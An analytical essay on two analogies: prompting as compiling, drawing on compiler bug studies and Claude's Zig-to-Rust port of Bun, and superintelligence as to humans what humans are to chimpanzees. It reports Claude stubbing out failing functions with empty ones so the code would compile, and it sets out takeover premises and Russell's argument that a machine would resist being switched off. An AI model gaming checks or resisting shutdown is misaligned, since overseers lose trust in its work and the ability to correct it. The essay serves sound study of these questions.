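Models can also deal with vagueness in ways that compilers can't. They can ask a question, read the shop's old reports, or look for a note about refunds, as a good programmer would. In this respect, prompting is more like delegating a job to a colleague than compiling a program, and people who delegate jobs usually arrange for somebody to check the work.

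### Mistakes without a limit

Compilers, like models, sometimes produce incorrect output. Yang and colleagues looked for compiler errors with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the outputs. Because every test program had only one permitted result, a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote suggested which.

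"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC mistranslated a short function that checked whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. Even-Mendoza, Cadar and Donaldson later found seven more silent mistranslations in recent versions of GCC, LLVM and Microsoft's compiler.

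The damage from a compiler's mistake also has no natural limit. If it mistranslates the line that decides which files to delete, the program may delete the wrong ones. In the forum discussion, one commenter contrasted a lost network message, which a computer requests again, with a model's mistake, which might delete a company's database. Another replied, correctly, that a model can't delete a database unless someone has given it access. The possible damage depends largely on what the program has permission to do, whoever or whatever wrote it.

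Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, accepts that ordinary compilers have bugs but argues that these are easier to fix than a language model's mistakes. When someone reports a compiler bug, the compiler's developers can find the faulty lines, repair them, and add a test that will fail if the bug returns. Nobody can reliably find the weights in a language model that caused a mistake and change only those.

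Csmith's results show what such repairs can achieve. In a run of one million random programs, LLVM 2.4 mistranslated about 7.5 per cent, while LLVM 2.8, released after many fixes, mistranslated about 0.0002 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates LLVM's improvement, because Yang and colleagues had reported many of those bugs and were testing with the same kind of program. They also found mistakes in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, but by early 2011 they had tested its development version for about six years of processor time without finding a silent mistranslation.

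A model's mistakes can also be harder to notice than a compiler's. Models learn from code that people wrote to make sense, so their mistakes tend to look reasonable. Trail of Bits describes a developer whose copy of its plagiarism detector, Vendetect, crashed. He asked Claude for help, and it wrongly identified a complicated function as the cause and rewrote it. The rewrite stopped the crash, but Vendetect no longer produced any results. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which his computer treated as the same name. The reviewer caught the problem because Vendetect's existing tests failed on the rewritten version.

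Tests can miss behavior that nobody asked for. In an essay that also appears as *Are LLMs a Higher Level of Abstraction?*, Lelanthran imagines someone who asks for a to-do list application and checks only that the list works. The program might pass every test and also publish the owner's passwords. This risk is a reason to limit a program's permissions and check what it does beyond the request. It's also the best reason to doubt that programmers can stop reading code, at least while those other checks are weak.

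### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

These objections are weaker when the person prompting already has a working program. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a case. Jarred Sumner had written Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the language Zig. Bun had 535,496 lines of code and kept crashing and leaking memory in ways that Rust, another language, can largely prevent, so Sumner wanted the same program in Rust.

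The translation took more than that request. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had Claude write the results down as a guide. He then tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for differences from the original, and another made the corrections. At peak, about 64 copies were working at once. The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner gave the models to fix next.

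At this stage, the instructions again left something unspecified. Sumner asked for all the parts of the program to compile, and Claude replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty ones, which also compile. He changed the instructions so that the reviewing copies would reject such workarounds.

The tests were a stricter standard. They were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they could check the Rust version the same way they had checked the Zig one. On one type of computer, they made more than 1.3 million checks. Eleven days after the work started, the new version passed all the tests on six platforms, and Sumner reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any. At public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

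Sumner later counted 19 known bugs that the translation had introduced, all of which the team had fixed by the time he wrote. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but meant different things. In Zig, for example, `assert` checks that something is true and always runs the code inside it. The released version of a Rust program omits the corresponding command and any code inside it. One such command contained the code that tracked files for updating web pages, so that code worked during testing but not in the released program.

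A compiler with a proof like CompCert's wouldn't make that mistake, because the two commands allow different behaviours. A set of tests checks only the cases someone thought of. Yang and colleagues concluded from their results that a fixed set of tests isn't enough for a compiler. Sumner's team acted on a similar view after finishing the translation, when they began feeding random inputs to the parts of Bun that read code. This led to around 15 further fixes.

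Anthropic owns Bun and makes Claude, so Sumner had an interest in a good result. Outsiders can check at least some of his account. Willison (2026) searched the Claude program on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. This supports the claim that Anthropic was already using the new version, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

A less successful rewrite suggests that the tests mattered a great deal. *Let's talk about LLMs* describes how Cloudflare used models to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites. The developers brought over tests feature by feature instead of using the whole set, and missed some that protected against security problems. The first public version couldn't run even the basic Next.js application. The two projects used different models and differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

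| Translation | What settles whether the result is right | What can still go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| C to machine instructions | the C standard | compiler bugs, and needs that C can't express |
| Bun in Zig to Bun in Rust | the old program and its tests | differences that no test covers |
| An English request to Python | the person who made the request | anything they didn't mention or check |

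Even in the middle row, the old program didn't fully specify the new one. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, which an exact copy would have kept, so somebody had to decide which of Bun's behaviours to preserve. Sumner also read much of the new code alongside the old, but the change added more than a million lines, so he relied heavily on the models' reviews and the tests.

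### How large a gain to expect

Some enthusiasts also use the comparison to predict that prompting will increase productivity as much as high-level languages did. Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet*, which *Let's talk about LLMs* discusses at length, gives a reason for doubt. Brooks thought that the hard part of software is deciding exactly what it should do, and that writing the decision down in code is the easier part. If a new tool removes a share p of the work and leaves the rest unchanged, the speed increases by a factor of

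1 / (1 − p)

To work ten times as fast, a team would have to remove nine-tenths of the work. Brooks suggested elsewhere that coding takes about one-sixth of the time on a project, so removing all of it would make the team only 1.2 times as fast. Models can also help with testing and planning, so the gain could be larger. Brooks also believed that the benefit of high-level languages saturates, because the first move away from machine details brought the biggest benefit and left less for later languages to remove.

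Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year for the rewrite of Bun that he finished in eleven days, which is 36 months of work against about a third of a month, or a factor of roughly 100. But the old program and its tests already contained most of the decisions about what Bun should do, so almost all the remaining work was the kind that Brooks considered easier, and the speedup counts against his argument less than it first appears to. The result is strong evidence that models can remove a great deal of that work when the decisions already exist. It is much weaker evidence about a new program whose owner is still deciding what it should do.

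Prompting is therefore to Python what Python is to assembly language only in how much it lets people leave out. That is a good reason to expect people to write less code by hand, but not to expect them to stop checking code, because a high-level language defines what a correct translation is, while a prompt needs tests, an older program or a person to supply that definition.

Programmers keep their C code and recompile it whenever they need the machine instructions. But with a language model, as one commenter on lelanthran's essay observed, they usually keep the code and throw away the conversation that produced it. The commenter said some people had tried keeping only written instructions and generating the code from them, so far without much success.

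## Will superintelligence be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees?

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in a 2014 book. Nobody has built one. People who try to describe it often place it as far above humans as humans are above apes, as Heraclitus did with the gods.

People use the comparison to support two different conclusions. One is that humans could lose control of their future, just as chimpanzees have no say in whether people cut down their forests. The other is that humans would be unable to understand a superintelligence's thinking, just as chimpanzees can't understand a stock exchange. Either could be true without the other. A burglar can empty a house using a plan the owner would easily understand, and a mathematician whose work nobody understands may have no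 desire to control anyone.

### What the defenders argue

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the work on determination rules, calls the first worry the gorilla problem. In his account, quoted in a Cato Institute review, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and gorillas now have little future beyond what humans allow them. Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once machines are much more intelligent than they are. He attributes our control over other species to our intelligence in a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*.

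*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) makes the argument without comparing humans to gorillas. It argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that humans will build systems more intelligent than themselves, so they will have to find a way to keep power over those systems forever. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. In his view, a highly competent machine and an incomplete description of what people want are enough to cause a catastrophe.

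Eliezer Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees differently in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, had argued that AI systems could not rapidly surpass humans by designing better and better AI systems. One of his reasons was that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have exceptional power over their circumstances. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same reasoning, we could infer that no human can walk on the moon because the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. Chollet also argued that the environment limits any individual's intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that this is true of chimpanzees too, and it didn't stop humans from becoming much smarter than chimpanzees.

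Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees here as a counterexample, which is easier to support than a three-term comparison because it only has to show that Chollet's general premise is false. He says he isn't trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. But Chollet, who thinks human ability lies mostly in civilisation, could narrow his premise to say that a better brain adds little once a civilisation exists. Chimpanzees aren't a counterexample to that premise, because they have no civilisation.

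Yudkowsky's better evidence against the narrower premise is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed human knowledge of it. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can practise it without waiting for events in the outside world.

Yudkowsky imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because it depends on a relation between pressure and temperature that nobody yet knew. He thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger. The two gaps also differ in kind, because we could teach the person from 1517 the missing physics, perhaps in an afternoon with a pump that warms up as it compresses air, but no lesson would teach it to a chimpanzee. Failing to recognise a plan in advance is therefore different from being unable to understand it however well someone explains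 it.

### Ants and anteater farms

That inability is hard to illustrate directly, because no human can give an example of an option that humans couldn't think of. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, avoids this problem by making humans the more capable party. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, so that humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it.

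In one of his imagined memoirs, the humans get great satisfaction from spearing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to colonies and spear the animals there. Some ants die when the humans are too slow. The ants don't know why this keeps happening, and they couldn't understand what an anteater farm is even if the humans tried to explain it.

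Other memoirs describe safer arrangements. If the humans may only give the ants information, they can tell them where food is, but they can't explain infectious disease when a deadly fungus arrives. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster, but the humans disagree about whether the ants would want this.

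The memoirs illustrate what could go wrong if a superintelligence had options we couldn't understand. They aren't evidence that it would have such options, and Conitzer doesn't claim they are. He concedes that the analogy fails in several ways, since ants can't direct people, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas people design AI.

Conitzer also considers whether AI will go only a little further than humans, so that we could still follow its reasoning with a lot of effort. He doubts this, partly because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit. He adds that after a century physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics. This second reason is weaker than it might seem, because physicists discovered the theory and use it to make extremely accurate predictions, whereas the ants have no theory of anteater farms.

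### Which relation would hold twice

The comparison needs a relation that holds between humans and chimpanzees and would hold again between a superintelligence and humans. Brain size is the easiest candidate to measure. A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimetres and a human's about 1,350, so the third proportional is

1,350² / 400 ≈ 4,600 cubic centimetres

An elephant's brain is about that size, and elephants neither rule us nor baffle us with their science. The number tells us nothing about power or comprehension, and an AI system has no brain to measure anyway. The other candidates are more relevant, but each runs into difficulty at one of the two steps:

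| Relation | Humans and chimpanzees | Superintelligence and humans | What it would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks faster | no clear difference | probably a very large difference | problems solved much sooner |
| Has language | humans only | both | no second step of this kind |
| Accumulates culture | humans far more | both, perhaps at very different rates | a lead in knowledge and technology |
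| Controls resources | humans, almost completely | unknown | loss of control, by assumption |

A difference in speed could matter a great deal. In the discussion of an online essay, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, one commenter imagines waking up for only one day a month while everyone else carries on. Other people would do a year of work in twelve of the commenter's days, and the commenter expects to be overwhelmed almost at once. But humans don't have this speed advantage over chimpanzees. Another commenter, summarising a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, says that chimpanzees react faster than humans in some complex tasks.

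Extra speed also helps less when the work involves waiting. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky suggests that making AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

Culture explains much more of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The writer David Chapman, quoted by a commenter, says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their power began to grow only when technologies accumulated. This probably underrates early humans. Another commenter points out that they already depended on methods of preparing food that they had to learn from each other. But a human brain without a culture to learn from clearly achieves much less.

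AI also depends on accumulated culture. One commenter doubts that a language model trained in 1950 could have done much, even with today's computers, because there was no internet for it to learn from. Today's models start with a large part of human culture, and future systems may add to it faster by copying themselves along with what they have learned. The essay expresses doubt that accumulating culture faster would make as big a difference as being able to accumulate it at all.

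Control of resources describes the position of chimpanzees very well, but using it as the shared relation assumes that humans will lose control. It is more useful as a reminder to watch who controls resources. If people hand over power stations, factories and weapons to AI systems, those systems gain power whether or not they are superintelligent.

### Whether language and culture could happen only once

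In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that the human advantage over chimpanzees comes mainly from two changes that cannot recur: developing symbolic language and developing technology that each generation improves. He calls these zero-to-one differences. A future system might predict the motion of the planets slightly better than we do, but that would be a much smaller advance than going from no physics to the physics we have.

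Vinding argues that we can already understand a good deal about minds far more capable than our own. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who was responding to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish don't understand us because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly, whereas humans have several sciences of the mind. Vinding also quotes Ramez Naam, the critic of time-horizon charts, who imagines that our descendants have turned the whole solar system into a computer. We could still use physics to work out how much it could calculate and how long its signals would take to reach another star.

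This is a good answer to anyone who thinks we would understand nothing about a superintelligence. But knowing the limits of a computer doesn't tell us what it is computing. Also, language can appear for the first time only once, but that doesn't rule out something equally important appearing later.

Vinding's argument against a sudden leap by a single machine is stronger. If humans became powerful through thousands of years of shared culture, their success doesn't show that improving one artificial brain would have a similar effect by itself. Brains clearly matter too, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn physics, but human power seems to have required both brains and culture.

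Vinding also questions the common picture in which all humans are close together on a scale of intelligence, with AI soon far above them. He uses the example of chess, where Elo ratings measure players' strength. A beginner is rated around 300, Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2,882, and the best possible player would have an estimated rating of around 3,600. Carlsen's record is therefore about 2,580 points above the beginner's rating but only about 720 below the estimated maximum. However, chess is only one game, and the estimated maximum is uncertain.

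The size of that last gap is misleading, however. If one player is d points below another, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

For a gap of 720 points, Carlsen's expected score is about 0.016 per game, or 1.6 points from 100 games, with a draw counting as half a point. The step above him is little more than a quarter as large as the step from the beginner to him, yet he would lose almost every game. The example supports Vinding's claim that the human range is wide, but it also shows that a fairly small further step can be decisive. That step needn't be incomprehensible either, since grandmasters study computers' games and learn from them.

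### Pen, paper and enough time

DragonGod, writing on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Vinding by arguing that no step beyond human intelligence could be a difference in kind. On this view, human brains are universal learners. Some ideas are too large to hold in mind at once, but people can extend their memory with pen, paper and computers, so a sufficiently motivated human with enough time could grasp anything. If so, greater intelligence would not expand the range of ideas that can be understood, just as adding more stacks to an automaton that already has two does not expand what it can compute.

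A person with unlimited paper and time can carry out any computation a computer can. But someone can carry out a computation without understanding it, as the man in Searle's Chinese room does.

One objection in the discussion is that an ant's brain is probably also a universal computer in this sense. The reply is that universal learning is a property of the human brain's software, which ants lack. That may be right, but then the mathematical result about computers no longer supports the argument, and DragonGod needs separate evidence that human software has no limits.

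Another commenter asks at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner. If there is a sharp boundary, someone should be able to say roughly where it is and why. If there isn't, perhaps a superintelligence could be more of a universal learner than the smartest human. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a property can increase gradually and still reach a maximum.

The strongest objection is that our failure to find ideas we could never grasp is poor evidence that none exist. A commenter asks what humans would observe if there were any. Presumably they would observe much what they do now, since they couldn't recognise or list such ideas. Someone else asks which part of the argument a chimpanzee couldn't have made about ants, shortly before humans took over the world. DragonGod could fairly reply that chimpanzees can't make arguments. That is an important difference,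 but it doesn't rule out a similar one between superintelligence and us.

Even if DragonGod is right, needing "enough time" could be a serious practical limit. If a superintelligence's plan took a trillion words to explain, someone reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 7,600 years to finish the explanation. In practice, the plan would be as opaque as one no human could ever understand. Several commenters therefore say that whether humans could eventually grasp everything matters little to the risks from AI.

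### One scale of intelligence or many

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, writes, "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept." Russell answers in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, it would then be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell says this is "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", which survive only because humans let them.

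The chimpanzees' memory shows that one species can dominate another without being better at everything, but this reply doesn't show that intelligence is a single scale. Russell says in his 2022 essay that no such scale applies to AI. He gives the examples of a search engine, which remembers very well but can't plan, and a chess program, which plans very well but can't remember.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the most careful argument against ranking intelligence on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and they see no principled way to weight them.

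Which of two minds ranks higher overall can depend on how we weight their abilities. Suppose a person scores 6 out of 10 for planning and 6 for recognising what is in a cluttered room, while an AI system scores 9 and 2. If both abilities count equally, the person is ahead by 6 to 5.5. If planning counts for four-fifths of the total, the same scores put the AI system ahead by 7.6 to 6. But if they compete at something that depends only on planning, the AI system has the advantage whichever weights we choose.

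Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman strengths with mistakes that few humans would make. They expect humans to remain better at some things as long as human and artificial minds work differently, so they think an uneven system is much more likely than one that outperforms humans at virtually everything. If they are right, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may never exist, and the comparison with chimpanzees would then apply to no actual system. Humans could still lose control to an uneven system.

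### What each conclusion needs

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* disputes the premise that the more intelligent species always dominates. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards and lions, but they don't control either species, and both sometimes kill chimpanzees. Human dominance therefore looks more like a single case than an instance of a general rule, and the author thinks it may have depended on some threshold. One commenter suggests that the threshold was the ability to make better weapons than other animals have.

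Even when two sides have equal technology, the more intelligent one doesn't always win. The same discussion mentions the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who has visibly made themselves unable to swerve can beat a cleverer one who still can.

A human example is a better source for the first conclusion than apes are. A commenter on DragonGod's argument imagines a medieval lord facing someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The two have the same kind of brain, and the lord could learn how gunpowder works, but perhaps not before his walls came down. An argument that humans could lose control of their future needs only premises like these:

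1. One or more AI systems gain a decisive advantage in the abilities that matter in a conflict, such as planning, persuasion, breaking into computers or designing weapons.
2. They use it in ways that conflict with what humans want.
3. Humans can't stop them in time.

AI systems could be dangerous without being better than humans at everything or having thoughts that humans can't understand. Conitzer describes a possible AI that understands the world less well than we do in some respects and couldn't keep itself running for more than a year, but suddenly deploys an organism that kills everyone. He finds this kind of danger more realistic than the idea that AI will be only slightly more intelligent than humans.

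All three premises are open to dispute, and the comparison with apes provides little evidence about any of them. The gorillas' ancestors didn't design humans, test them or decide what to let them control, whereas people can do all of this with AI. This difference may be critical. Russell replies that people can't specify their objectives completely, and that a machine pursuing an objective has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it couldn't achieve the objective once it was off. We can examine that claim by studying AI systems and the people who run them.

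The second conclusion does need something like the demanding version of the ape comparison. A superintelligence would have to differ from us in a way that no amount of teaching could overcome, just as no amount of teaching could get a chimpanzee to learn physics. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that such differences exist, but not that there is another one between us and a superintelligence. Neither greater speed nor more knowledge would create one by itself.

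### What today's uneven abilities show

AI systems already have the uneven pattern of abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing broad conclusions from a narrow test, whether a system does well or badly. A high IQ score may go with other abilities in humans, but that doesn't mean it does in a language model. A bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general ability, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it.

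For the first conclusion, a weakness matters only if it affects something the system would need. A model that fails an altered version of the surgeon riddle might still be dangerously good at breaking into computers, which we would have to test separately. An inability to repair machines would be a serious obstacle if keeping control meant running power stations and factories for years, but it would matter much less if a single destructive act were enough. Similarly, a model's lead in mathematics is weak evidence that it could persuade a government to hand over power.

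The strangeness of today's systems is weak evidence for the second conclusion, that AI will have thoughts beyond human comprehension. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers, which are programs that label what is in a picture. Changes that people can't see may cause a classifier to label a picture wrongly. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people don't notice. This way of recognising objects is unfamiliar, but the researchers were able to discover and explain it. Anthropic's researchers also needed special tools to find out how Claude adds two numbers, but a schoolchild could understand the method they found.

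Better evidence would be a result that we could confirm was correct but that experts couldn't understand after years of study, even with AI systems doing their best to explain it. One example would be a proof that a computer can check line by line but that no mathematician can follow. We would then have to find out whether the proof was only too long for anyone to take in, which DragonGod's view allows, or contained a short step that nobody could learn to understand.
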